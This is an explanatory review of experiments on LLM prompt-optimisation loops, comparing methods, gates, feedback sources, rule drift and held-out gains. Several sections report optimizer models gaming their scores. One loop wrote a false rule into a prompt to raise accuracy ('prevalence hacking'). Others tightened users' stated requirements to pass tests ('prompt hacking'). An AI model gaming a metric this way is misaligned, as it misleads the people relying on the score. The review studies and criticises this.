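Melcer and colleagues ran the most thorough set of ablations, which cost about $42,500 in model calls. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, for every role in the loop. The three datasets were GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions), Web of Lies (puzzles about which of three people tell the truth) and Multistep Arithmetic (sums with invented operators). Each run started from a one-sentence prompt and took ten steps, with three training questions per step.

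The researchers ran each configuration without a validation gate 30 times. In gated runs, the program tested three rewrites per step on 50 validation questions. These runs used far more tokens, so the researchers ran each gated configuration only five times.

Like TextGrad, the full method makes three requests: one for feedback on the answers, one for feedback on the prompt, and one for a new prompt. The table compares it with four reduced versions in the ungated runs.

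| Change to the method | GPQA Diamond | Web of Lies | Multistep Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request for a new prompt instead of three | No clear difference | Worse | No clear difference |
| Wrong answers in the feedback | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| No correct answers in the feedback | No clear difference | Worse | No clear difference |
| A request to improve the prompt, with no outputs or feedback | Worse | Worse | Worse |

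To create the wrong answers, the researchers moved the correct option one place along in GPQA, made up a random answer in Web of Lies, and added a random number between −10 and 10 to the correct answer in Multistep Arithmetic. Each question kept the same wrong answer, so a method that learned from its data could have learned the errors. Accuracy on the test questions did not fall significantly in any of 12 comparisons, which covered one and three requests, with and without a gate. These errors were random, but an attacker could choose errors that do damage.

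The last row of the table shows that feedback still helped. Asking a model to improve the prompt without seeing any outputs raised accuracy on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic, but less than feedback did, and on Web of Lies it seems to have produced a worse prompt than the starting one. The paper's main text reports the advantage of feedback for two datasets, but a p-value of 0.005 in the appendix indicates that it holds for GPQA too. Asking only for a rephrasing with the same meaning didn't help on any of the three datasets.

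Melcer and colleagues think that rewriting mostly adds general advice, such as to reason step by step, to avoid answering "unknown", or to be brief enough to stay within the output limit. An optimizer model can infer this advice from the outputs even if the answers shown with them are wrong. This probably also explains why missing answers hurt performance on Web of Lies but wrong answers didn't. A random answer to one of these puzzles usually includes at least one definite yes or no, so it still encourages the task model to give a definite answer.

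*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) found something similar in a neighbouring problem, where models write software tests and improve them with feedback. It compared real feedback with a placebo that gave only a rough indication of progress. In the main comparison, real feedback raised the share of planted bugs that the tests caught by 0.1 points for one Qwen model and lowered it by 0.5 points for another, both well within chance. On a different measure, real feedback had a small advantage for one model. The researchers added the placebo analysis after seeing their earlier results.

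A result of "no clear difference" means little unless the experiment could have detected a difference. Statistical power is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Each ungated comparison between right and wrong answers had 79 per cent power to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect, while each gated comparison had only 12 per cent. The gated runs therefore provide almost no evidence about whether wrong answers are harmless when there is a gate, and even the ungated runs could easily have missed a small loss. In one exploratory test, which used gated runs on Multistep Arithmetic with wrong training answers, wrong answers in the validation set lowered accuracy further, presumably because the gate was then choosing prompts by a false score.

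The researchers also let the loop run for 100 steps, or ten passes through the same 30 questions. In five runs per dataset, training accuracy after ten passes was about the same as after one. When the training answers were wrong, the loop didn't fit the prompts to them. By contrast, a neural network trained this way would memorise the questions, and its training accuracy would keep rising while its test accuracy levelled off or fell. Earlier work with OPRO had found improvement over many steps. Melcer and colleagues suggest that older models changed the prompt a little at a time, while newer ones write a fairly complete prompt at the first step.

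### A false rule that raised the score

In some of the Web of Lies runs, a critic model graded each answer from 0 to 100 without seeing the correct one. The program used the correct answers only to improve the critic's prompt. One of these runs produced an unusually good prompt with eight sections. The researchers tested each section alone, then the whole prompt with each section removed, and found that the third section was responsible for the prompt's success. That section contains the false statement that the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". In some puzzles, it is impossible to work out whether a particular person is lying, and the correct answer for that person is "unknown".

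The rule developed in these steps:

1. The task model answered "unknown" for every person in a batch of three puzzles.
2. The critic gave one of these answers a score of zero and wrote that Raymond, Murphy and Sima all tell the truth. In fact, the puzzle leaves one of the three undetermined.
3. The model that wrote feedback on the answers turned this into a general claim. It wrote that the task model had given up too easily and that such puzzles are designed to have definitive answers.
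4. The feedback on the prompt recommended that the prompt should strongly emphasise this.
5. The optimizer model added the claim, along with an instruction to avoid concluding "unknown" prematurely.
6. Two rewrites later, the claim had gained the word "ALWAYS", and another line stated that the people named in the question always have determinable truth values.

The false rule raises accuracy because "unknown" is seldom correct and the task model uses it too often. Suppose the model answers "unknown" on 40 of 100 puzzles and is right on 8 of them. If the rule makes it give definite answers instead, it loses those 8 but may get 20 of the other 32 right, which would raise its accuracy by 12 points. Melcer and colleagues call this prevalence hacking. The rule "when in doubt, answer no" would have the same effect in the shop's prompt.

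This is drift even though the score went up. The intended objective is to work out what follows from the statements, including recognising when nothing does. A model that follows the new prompt makes up an answer to every undetermined puzzle. A held-out test set wouldn't reveal the problem, because it contains the same small share of such puzzles as the training set. Someone would have to read the rule and recognise that it is false, or measure accuracy on the undetermined puzzles separately. The rule may be fine for an author who only ever wants a high score on this mix of puzzles, but the prompt would stop working as soon as the mix changed, and it includes no warning about this.

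When the feedback included the real answers, the loop usually wrote softer advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown". This advice is better, but accuracy was lower because the task model often followed it only partly and gave up anyway. A loop that selects by score would therefore choose the false rule over the true one.

### What a gate contributes

A gate could help by blocking rewrites that lower accuracy, or by giving the program several new prompts to choose from at each step. Melcer and colleagues separated these effects in the critic-based version of Web of Lies, where gating had helped most. They did 40 new ungated runs, and 15 gated runs for each number of rewrites per step from one to five. If blocking bad rewrites were the main benefit, gated runs with one rewrite per step should already beat ungated runs.

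It didn't (p = 0.44). With five rewrites per step, the gated runs were clearly better (p = 0.0014), and accuracy was weakly correlated with the number of rewrites (0.25). Most of the benefit in this setting seems to have come from the extra rewrites. The researchers are cautious about generalising, since the 100-step runs included many more rewrites and still levelled off early, which may mean that bad rewrites were cancelling out good ones.

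### Drawing and selecting without feedback

If much of the improvement comes from drawing extra prompts, a program that only draws prompts and selects the best should do well. The simple method in Chen's November 2026 audit does this, leaving out most of GEPA, including the written feedback. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it tied with GEPA on average while using 55 per cent fewer rollouts, although the separate scores are more informative than the average.

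| Benchmark | Unoptimised | GEPA | Draw and select | Rollouts, GEPA | Rollouts, draw and select |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several searches) | 36.1 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 6,871 | 1,020 |
| HoVer (claims to check by several searches) | 40.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 7,051 | 7,068 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.5 | 3,593 | 620 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 2,426 | 920 |
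| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 1,839 | 320 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 55.8 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 1,839 | 620 |

Chen treats the scores as measures of performance at a given budget, not as a ranking, because the budgets were unequal and the scores come from a single seed. On HoVer, the simple method got GEPA's full budget only after a run with 620 rollouts had scored 45.7. Using that score would have lowered the method's average from 61.1 to 59.6.

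Chen also gave the simple method more rollouts on two other tasks, bringing the comparison closer to equal budgets. With 6,120 rollouts on HotpotQA, its score rose to 63.7 with GPT-4.1 Mini, 1.3 points behind GEPA, but didn't improve with Qwen3 8B. On LiveBench-Math, tripling the rollouts raised validation accuracy but lowered test accuracy, leaving them 13 to 21 points apart. With more draws, the program increasingly selected prompts that suited its particular validation questions.

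GEPA kept an advantage on several reasoning tasks. With Qwen3 8B, it led by 2 points on HotpotQA, 4 on AIME-2025 and 5.5 on LiveBench-Math. But the simple method won with both models on HoVer, which also requires several steps of reasoning. Chen removed several parts of GEPA together, so the comparison can't show that written criticism is responsible for GEPA's lead. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) gives some reason to think it is, since rewriting from feedback contributed more than merging on every task and with both models tested.

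Chen made a similar comparison with StablePrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts. Without that training, accuracy on classification tasks stayed within half a point of the full method's, at about a third of the cost. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points on a broad set of exam questions and by 2.3 points on tasks with open-ended answers.

On PUPA, GEPA's prompt was 1,180 tokens long and included exceptions drawn from particular training examples. The simple method's prompt scored higher; it was 270 tokens long and stated one general rule about removing private details.

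### Learning from failures or successes

Two other groups argue that it matters much more which examples the feedback comes from. *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that feedback on correct answers is mostly noise, and that a loop that works only on failures produces an over-specialised prompt. In its most striking example, the starting prompt had an accuracy of 74.1 per cent. One rewrite based on a failed question raised accuracy to 88.9 per cent, and one based on a correctly answered question lowered it to 38.5 per cent. When the loop continued on hard cases without a gate, the prompt grew to more than 1,000 tokens and accuracy fell to 73.2 per cent after 12 steps.

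Another of their prompts, for general yes-or-no questions, shows how this happens. By the end, it contained instructions to define what counts as a "project" and to distinguish television shows, films, specials and spin-offs. One training question had evidently become a permanent rule. The prompt also included an instruction to check the conclusion against a known correct answer, which the model wouldn't have.

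STEVE therefore generates feedback only from failures and adds a gate that penalises regressions. At step t, it scores each rewrite on a few hard cases and on 20 examples from a pool that the starting prompt got right:

gate score = improvement on hard cases − (1.5 + 0.1t) × loss on the preserved examples

The gate accepts the best rewrite if this score is above zero. For example, if a rewrite fixes one of four hard cases but breaks three of the 20 others, its score at step 0 is 0.25 − 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.025, and the gate accepts it. At step 5 the multiplier has risen from 1.5 to 2, so the score is −0.05 and the gate rejects it.

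Xu and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the task model, and GPT-4o wrote the feedback and the prompts.

| Version | GSM8K | StrategyQA | Object Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 76.3 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Correct examples only | 76.5 | 86.8 | 76.1 |
| All examples | 82.5 | 90.1 | 87.1 |
| Failures only, no gate | 84.1 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| Full STEVE | 86.2 | 93.2 | 95.7 |

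The order of the results fits the paper's argument, but the effects are much smaller than in the opening example. Feedback from correct answers left accuracy within two points of the starting prompt, a difference that could easily be chance on tests of 100 questions. The version without a gate did not collapse after 12 steps, probably because the program used validation data to pick the best prompt from the whole run. The scores for "all examples" are identical to those the paper gives for TextGrad, so this row seems to be TextGrad. If so, it should be compared with the version that uses only failures and has no gate, which scored 1.4 to 5.1 points higher.

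Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5.4 mini as the task model. STEVE beat TextGrad by 8 and 10 points on two hard symbolic tasks, but by only 0.1 points on 1,009 maths problems and 0.5 points on 800 coding problems.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Loss, No Gain*, agree with STEVE about over-specialisation but disagree about correct examples. Their method, GRACE, shows the optimizer model three failures and three successes at each step and tells it to fix the errors while keeping what already works. A gate accepts the rewrite only if validation accuracy improves. After five rejections in a row, the optimizer model compresses the prompt by merging repetitions and replacing narrow rules with general ones.

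With DeepSeek-V3 as the task model on a question-classification task, using five failures and one success per step improved performance quickly at first, but it then stagnated. Using one failure and five successes improved it slowly, and a balanced mix worked best. Accepting every rewrite or never compressing the prompt made the final result worse. In a worked example on a different task, validation accuracy rose from 89.3 to 94.6 per cent in three steps, then fell to 92.9 and 91.1 over two further rewrites with more detailed rules. After the prompt was compressed, accuracy reached 96.4 per cent. These scores are consistent with a validation set of only 56 examples, in which the difference between 94.6 and 92.9 would be a single answer, so the example illustrates over-specialisation but is weak evidence for it.

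### Why the findings differ

The disagreement about correct examples may come from what the optimizer model is told to do with them. STEVE builds on TextGrad, and its instructions call for feedback that is "very creative, critical, and intelligent". A model told to criticise a correct answer will probably invent a fault, and the next rewrite then changes something that was working. GRACE, by contrast, uses correct answers as examples of behaviour to preserve.

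The same difference helps reconcile STEVE with the wrong-answer experiment. When Melcer and colleagues replaced the correct answers with wrong ones, nearly every output looked like a failure, including the good ones. The feedback got the details wrong but still recommended more careful work, which often helps on hard puzzles. STEVE's experiment with correct examples removed the failures, which left little reason to recommend anything.

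Overfitting also meant different things in the two studies. Melcer and colleagues looked for memorised training questions, which would raise training accuracy, and found none. Xu and colleagues looked for falling test accuracy, which can happen without memorising if long instructions cause the task model to get easy questions wrong. Xu and colleagues' loop returned to the hardest cases at every step, while the 100-step runs cycled through all the training questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also a much weaker model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and may perform worse with a long, rigid prompt.

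The strength of the evidence also differs. Melcer and colleagues based their main conclusions on 30 runs per configuration, while Xu and colleagues averaged three runs and gave no margins of error. In one of STEVE's checks, a gate with 5 preserved examples reached 92.0 per cent, one with 20 reached 95.7, and one with 40 reached 91.0. The best number may lie in the middle, but these differences could also be noise, and they are as large as most of the gaps in the table above.

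*What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) came closest to a direct test. It used one model (Qwen3.5-9B), one search method and five datasets, and varied what the optimizer model saw. Showing it only failures gave the largest average gain over the starting prompt, 8.0 points, compared with 7.5 for a balanced mix of failures and successes. Most of the 8.0-point gain came from LiveBench-Math, where accuracy rose from 34.0 to 67.7 per cent. On the other four datasets, the average gain was about 1.5 points for failures alone and 2.3 for the balanced mix.

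Adding successes to the feedback did not reliably protect answers that were already correct, either. On LiveBench-Math, the final prompt got 7.5 per cent of previously correct answers wrong after feedback from failures alone, and 25 per cent after a balanced mix of failures and successes. On IFBench, the mix did better, with 11.5 per cent against 19.2 per cent for failures alone. Writing prompts without seeing any examples, then testing them on three examples and on a larger validation set, gave an average gain of 4.5 points, slightly more than the 3.6 from an unsorted sample of examples. Zhou and Cheng ran each search only once and did not equalise the amount of computation, so small differences may not hold up in repeated runs. Their results still cast doubt on any general rule about failures and successes, and a developer would do better to compare both on the task at hand.

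### How far the gradient analogy holds

The gradient analogy does not explain why rewriting works. A numerical gradient calculated from wrong answers moves a network towards those answers, and repeated steps fit the training data more and more closely. Neither happened in the ablations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That evidence covers only one model and three reasoning datasets, but other experiments support the same conclusion.

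In ordinary training, a larger batch of examples gives a steadier gradient because random errors average out. But *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* (2025) found that feedback on 100 examples at a time could be long and unstable. In one run, the feedback encouraged more detailed explanations at two early steps and criticised verbosity at a later one.

The chain rule has no reliable counterpart either. *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026) passed TextGrad's feedback back through increasingly long chains of model calls while revising solutions to problems. The messages grew from about 3,000 to 40,000 tokens. Summaries kept them short but lost the content, so a correction to one multiplication became general advice to check the arithmetic.

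A weaker version of the analogy between textual feedback and gradients is easier to defend. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) describes textual feedback as a rough indication of which direction to try, "not a literal gradient", and says it carries more information than a score. The paper proves that such feedback can make a search much faster under idealised assumptions, but doesn't claim that these hold for real prompts. *optimize_anything* (2026) has direct evidence that extra information helps. On one prompt-optimisation task, the search reached a validation score of 0.80 within 100 rollouts when feedback included separate scores for each aspect of the output, but took about 600 with a single overall score. The final test scores were 86.3 with separate scores and 82.5 with a single score.

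Giving a model records of earlier attempts does not always lead it to write a better prompt, even where one exists. *From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested instructions for two small models playing text-based games. Instructions written by people raised the success rate by 5 points. Instructions that models generated from records of earlier games did not reliably beat a fixed prompt, even with more detailed records or a GEPA search.

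## Experiments that check requirements the score leaves out

The ablations judged rewritten prompts mainly by accuracy. Several studies from 2026 also checked whether the replies still followed the prompt's other rules, and examined individual answers as well as averages.

### Rules that the optimisers were not scored on

The most direct test is Han and Kim's (2026) *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* They preregistered their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs. They ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad three times each on three tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the task model and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the optimizer model. Two of the tasks, HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0, consist of questions about a supplied text, and HotpotQA's answers depend on several paragraphs. The third, IFEval, consists of requests with precise instructions.

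For the two question-answering tasks, the starting prompt had one sentence for each of these rules:

- **Format:** reply with a single JSON object and nothing else.
- **Citation (HotpotQA only):** list the titles of the supporting paragraphs, using only titles that appear in the text.
- **Abstention:** answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the text does not contain enough information.
- **Length:** keep the answer to 20 words or fewer.

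The optimisers could rewrite the whole prompt, but their score counted only exact matches with the correct answer. A program, not an LLM judge, checked every reply against each rule. Han and Kim also removed the supporting paragraphs from 150 of the 450 HotpotQA test questions, so the right response to those was to abstain.

Their main measure is net regression, the number of new violations of a rule minus the number of repaired ones, divided by the number of test questions. For example, if a new prompt causes 60 new violations on a 450-question test and repairs 15 old ones, net regression is 45/450, or 10 percentage points.

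On HotpotQA, exact match rose by 21 to 34 points, but net regression in citation was 10.7 points for TextGrad, 22.3 for GEPA and 41.6 for MIPROv2. Randomness in the replies can't explain this, because running the starting prompt twice produced new violations in at most 0.7 per cent of cases. The other two tasks showed no such regression. On SQuAD 2.0, accuracy roughly doubled and the model broke the abstention rule slightly less often. On IFEval, the starting prompt already scored 90.8 per cent and optimisation barely changed that score.

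Han and Kim then noticed that violations of the citation, abstention and length rules rose and fell together across the HotpotQA runs. The optimised prompts led the model to write its reasoning before the JSON object, but the experiment limited every reply to 200 tokens, so many replies ended before the answer began. The program found no JSON object in these replies and, under a rule fixed in advance, counted every content requirement as broken. They account for 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations.

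When Han and Kim ran the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the apparent damage disappeared. The table shows HotpotQA results, averaged over three runs. A negative net regression means the new prompt followed the rule more often than the starting prompt.

| Measure | Token limit | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
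| Exact match | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| No readable answer | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| No readable answer | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net regression, citation | 200 | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| Net regression, citation | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Net regression, abstention | 200 | – | 18.9 | 22.4 | 10.4 |
| Net regression, abstention | 1,024 | – | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 |

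This analysis was not planned in advance, but the explanation is convincing because only the token limit changed between the two sets of results. The optimisers had not made the model cite badly or guess when it should abstain.

They did leave the format rule broken. With the larger limit, 26 to 62 per cent of replies had reasoning before the JSON object, compared with 2.7 per cent under the starting prompt. Replies under the starting prompt broke the rule more often, about 90 per cent of the time, but mostly by putting code-block marks around the object, which a program can easily strip. Reasoning is harder to deal with. If the shop's script reads only the last line of each reply, a long preamble doesn't lower the score, but the customer has to read it.

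The rules mostly stayed in the prompts. A text search found each rule's key phrase in 61 of 63 cases, but 27 of those 61 still showed the measured regressions. This is evidence against the simplest account of drift, in which the optimizer model drops a rule while tidying the prompt. The evidence is limited because a text search can't detect whether other sentences weaken or contradict a rule, and because each run tried at most ten prompts, so a longer run would have more chances to lose a rule. Han and Kim also estimate that, with so few runs, they could have missed regressions smaller than about 15 points.

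Adding instructions can make a model follow a content rule less often, even when nothing is truncated. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added hand-written general rules to the prompts of two small models and tested them on 30 cases per task. With Qwen 2.5 7B, correct JSON extractions rose from 4 to 22, but replies to questions about supplied documents that passed the citation and content checks fell from 26 to 9. With Llama 3 8B, the same rules slightly improved both results. A rewriting loop scored only on Qwen's extractions would have accepted the added rules. The models are old, and the checks only test for citation marks and expected terms.

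### The cost of protecting the rules

Han and Kim tested two gates for the unscored rules. The first retests the three best prompts after an ordinary run and accepts one only if no rule shows a net regression from the starting prompt. On HotpotQA, it rejected all 21 candidates and returned the starting prompt every time, so the whole gain in accuracy was lost. On SQuAD 2.0, it kept a rewritten prompt in five of nine runs, and average exact match was 50 to 61 per cent instead of 72 to 78. Zero regression is too strict a standard for 150 to 200 validation questions. In three HotpotQA runs, the starting prompt itself failed when retested because one or two answers had changed.

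The second gate applies during optimisation. Any reply that breaks a rule scores zero, and the feedback identifies the violation. With GEPA, the share of HotpotQA replies that were strictly valid JSON rose from 19 to 74 per cent, while exact match fell by 6 points. With TextGrad, the share rose from 64 to 78 per cent, while exact match fell by 14 points. MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt in all six of its gated question-answering runs. That prompt scored close to zero under this gate, because the code-block marks in its replies broke the format rule almost every time, but Han and Kim could not determine why MIPROv2 found nothing better.

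Neither gate met the preset target of halving new violations while losing at most one point of accuracy. For the content rules on HotpotQA, a larger token limit worked better than either gate because it addressed the cause, which was truncated replies. A developer who sees several rules fail at once should therefore look for a shared cause before adding a penalty for each rule.

### Prompts that tighten the rules

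Putting a rule into the score creates a different problem, because an optimizer model can raise the score by making the rule stricter than its author wanted. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) call this prompt hacking in *PrefPO*. They studied it on 148 IFEval requests that GPT-4o sometimes failed, treating each request as a prompt to improve. They compared TextGrad with their own method, PrefPO, in which GPT-5 first compares the outputs of two prompts without seeing the prompts. It picks the better output, explains the choice, and then rewrites the prompt that produced the worse one.

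TextGrad's prompts were on average 14.7 times as long as the originals, and PrefPO's were 4.7 times as long. One original request was for a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, with a specified question as its last line. TextGrad's version is 4,002 characters long and PrefPO's is 350, and both passed every test. TextGrad's version bans apostrophes, contractions and accented letters from the whole poem, and includes a checking routine written partly in code.

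The hacks included changing a request for at least 50 sentences to exactly 65 and lowering a 300-word limit to 200. An LLM judge flagged 86 per cent of TextGrad's prompts and 37 per cent of PrefPO's. It also flagged 12.8 per cent of the original, unoptimised prompts, and no human checked its judgements, so the gap between the methods is more reliable than the rates.

These changes may not all deserve the name. An author who allows 300 words will probably accept 280, so a small safety margin does little harm. But the ban on apostrophes makes the poem worse for the sake of one closing line, and the score doesn't reflect this because it covers only the listed criteria.

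The extra length made little difference to performance. TextGrad's prompts passed all 20 test runs for 84.5 per cent of the requests and PrefPO's for 82.4 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. But when Singhal and colleagues told the optimizer model to make minimal changes, the prompts grew to only 2.2 times their original length and the pass rate fell to 75.7 per cent. Some of the added text was evidently useful, so limiting length can reduce performance.

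### Cases gained and lost

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, compare the results of two prompts case by case. A recovery is the opposite of a regression, a case that goes from wrong to right. With R recoveries and G regressions:

net change = R − G

churn = R + G

Accuracy depends only on the net change, while churn counts every case whose result changed.

In their experiments, GPT-5 rewrote prompts for GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 Mini over at most three rounds. There was no validation gate, so each rewrite became the basis for the next. At the end of most runs, the program returned the version with the best validation accuracy.

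One task was to decide whether a courtroom statement counts as hearsay under American law. The starting prompt only asked for a decision, and GPT-4.1 Mini got 35 of 49 test questions right. The returned prompt laid out a six-step procedure, and the model got 36 right. The gain of one came from 7 recoveries and 6 regressions, so churn was 13, more than a quarter of the test set. A lawyer who relied on the old prompt would now get wrong answers to six questions that the model used to get right.

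Churn was at least five times the net change in five of the nine combinations of task and model. Some churn is random. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on 42 instruction-following questions, one result changed, compared with ten after a rewrite. This was only one check on one task, but it suggests that most of the churn there came from the new prompt. GPT-4.1 Mini had ten recoveries and no regressions on a task about removing private details, so a large improvement need not cause regressions.

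Mitra and Mahmud also tested whether telling the optimizer model about recoveries and regressions would help. On the hearsay task with GPT-4o mini, this lowered churn on the training examples from 5.2 to 3.1 per round, but test accuracy fell by more than 5 points with or without the extra information.

### Retention over repeated rewrites

The drift measure in *Learning from Prompt itself*, whose optimiser is called HAPO, counts only correct answers that become wrong. Sₜ₋₁ is the set of examples that the previous prompt got right, and Fₜ is the subset that the new prompt gets wrong. Vertical bars mean the number of examples in a set.

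Retention(t) = (|Sₜ₋₁| − |Fₜ|) / |Sₜ₋₁|

Drift(t) = 1 − Retention(t)

If we treat the whole run in the hearsay example as one rewrite, retention is 29 out of 35 (83 per cent) and drift is 17 per cent, even though accuracy rose.

HAPO also averages drift over all the rounds so far, and a low average can conceal a large total loss. Suppose that each rewrite keeps 95 per cent of the solved cases and recovers none. The share left after ten rewrites is:

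0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If drift is 5 per cent in every round, half of HAPO's 10 per cent limit, about 60 of 100 cases that the starting prompt handled correctly are still correct after ten rounds. After 20 rounds, the most that HAPO allows, about 36 are. Each round's figure compares the new prompt only with the one before it, so a case lost in round two no longer counts in round three. To find the total loss, a developer has to compare the latest prompt with the starting prompt, as Han and Kim did.

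Assuming no recoveries is pessimistic for scored examples, because accuracy would fall every round and a validation gate would normally reject such rewrites. The assumption is more realistic for requirements the score doesn't measure, such as the shop's rule about names and addresses.

Real runs can also recover from a bad rewrite. In a hearsay run with GPT-4o mini, the first rewrite made the model get 7 of the 17 validation questions wrong that it had got right with the starting prompt. The second rewrite gained seven correct answers and lost none. A strict 10 per cent limit would have stopped this run after the first rewrite. That would have done no harm, because the model got one fewer test question right with the final prompt than with the starting prompt.

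### Gains that shrink on new examples

The hearsay runs also show that validation scores can overstate improvement. With GPT-4.1 Mini, validation accuracy rose from 76 to 96 per cent, but the model answered only one more test question correctly. In the 17 runs by Mitra and Mahmud that returned a rewritten prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 on test examples. Of the 12 runs that improved on validation, nine also improved on the test set and three did slightly worse.

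Part of such a gap comes from selection noise. In these runs the optimizer model also saw the validation examples as feedback, which can widen the gap. In a separate check with an earlier version of the program, accuracy on 64 hearsay questions rose from 68.8 to 73.4 per cent when the optimizer model had not seen them, and to 95.3 per cent when it had. Melcer and colleagues found no such fitting to seen examples over 100 steps, but they used an older optimizer model and showed it only three questions at a time.

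Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, measured the gap for GEPA and SkillOpt with two recent open models. SkillOpt edits a document of advice that the model reads along with its prompt, and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a separate set of examples. The table shows the gains, in points, on the examples used for selection and on the test set.

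| Model | Task | Method | Gain in selection | Gain on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | HotpotQA | GEPA | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | HotpotQA | SkillOpt | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | MATH-500 | GEPA | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | MATH-500 | SkillOpt | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | HotpotQA | GEPA | 0 (kept starting prompt) | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | HotpotQA | SkillOpt | 15.6 | −3.2 |
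| Qwen3.8-27B | MATH-500 | GEPA | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | MATH-500 | SkillOpt | 6.0 | 3.6 |

The rows are not exactly comparable, because GEPA's selection score also rewards correct format and completed replies. Even so, the largest selection gain came with a loss on the test set. DeepSeek's two selection gains of 6.0 points on mathematics shrank to 4.4 and 0.4 points on the test set. The smaller test gain was predictable, because when Giummarra and colleagues simulated 20 edits with no real benefit on SkillOpt's 50 selection questions, the best of them typically appeared to gain 6.2 points by luck.

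More validation data can improve both the prompt and the estimate of its gain. Hu and Tang ran MIPROv2 on a question-classification task with a validation set of 16 items and with a larger one. With the larger set, the gain on test data rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points, and the program's overestimate of its gain fell from 5.5 points to 0.7. With 16 items, six to nine candidates tied for the best score in some runs, and MIPROv2 kept the first.

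Some loops perform nearly as well on unseen data as on the data used for refinement. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) describes a loop that refined prompts for extracting facts from hospital discharge summaries. The results were about the same on the 150 notes used for refinement as on 150 unseen ones, and only slightly lower on 5,000. But the loop was measured by how closely the outputs of different prompts matched, and matching outputs can still be wrong. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that instructions written from feedback can carry over to test data better than worked examples, contrary to earlier findings.

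A held-out test set can be too easy if it comes from the same source as the training data. *TextReg* (2026) describes prompts that keep their accuracy on such a test set but do worse on harder or slightly different tasks. Like the over-specialised prompts in STEVE's experiments, these prompts have often become longer and more full of narrow instructions. If all 200 of the shop's old messages are about clothes, testing the new prompt on some of them can't show how well it will work for a message about returning a kettle.

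## Experiments in which the feedback is faulty

In ablations by Melcer and colleagues, random wrong answers in the feedback did little measurable harm. A fault that pushes every round in the same direction is more dangerous, because the optimizer model can build it into the prompt. Researchers have studied feedback that mixes several criteria or overlooks a defect in the starting prompt, graders that miss the same problems as the writer, and false scores.

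### Feedback on several criteria at once

Developers also use rewriting loops to improve the prompts of LLM judges, which often grade a text on several criteria in one call. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) extended TextGrad to a judge that grades news summaries from 1 to 5 for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency with the source article. The starting prompt's instruction for each criterion was "Rate from 1 to 5", and the loop could rewrite only these four instructions. Qwen3-8B was the task model, and a much larger Qwen3 model wrote the feedback and the new instructions.

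At each step, one call critiques the judge's scores, another turns the critiques into suggested edits, and a third rewrites the instructions. Each call can handle the criteria separately (S) or combined (C), and Darshan and Divekar tested four arrangements:

- **SSS:** every call handles one criterion at a time.
- **SSC:** the critiques and suggestions are separate, but one call rewrites all four instructions.
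- **SCC:** the critiques are separate, but one call writes suggestions for all four criteria and another rewrites all the instructions.
- **CCC:** every call handles all four criteria together.

They also optimised a separate prompt for each criterion. The table shows the gain in rank correlation between the judge's scores and those of human experts, averaged over the four criteria and three runs. Specificity is a rating out of 10 for how closely the suggested edits focus on one criterion.

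| Arrangement | Specificity, Qwen3 | Gain, Qwen3 with gate | Gain, Qwen3 without gate | Gain, DeepSeek v4 with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate prompts | 9.0 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.117 |
| SSS | 9.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.037 |
| SSC | 9.0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.039 |
| SCC | 3.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.039 |
| CCC | 3.8 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.026 |

Each gain compares the starting prompt with the best of 12 steps, so it can't be negative. In 6 of the 10 configurations with Qwen3, no step beat "Rate from 1 to 5". Without a gate, some prompts became much worse. For example, the correlation for SSC fell from 0.283 to 0.184 by step 7. The gate prevented such falls but could not supply better rewrites.

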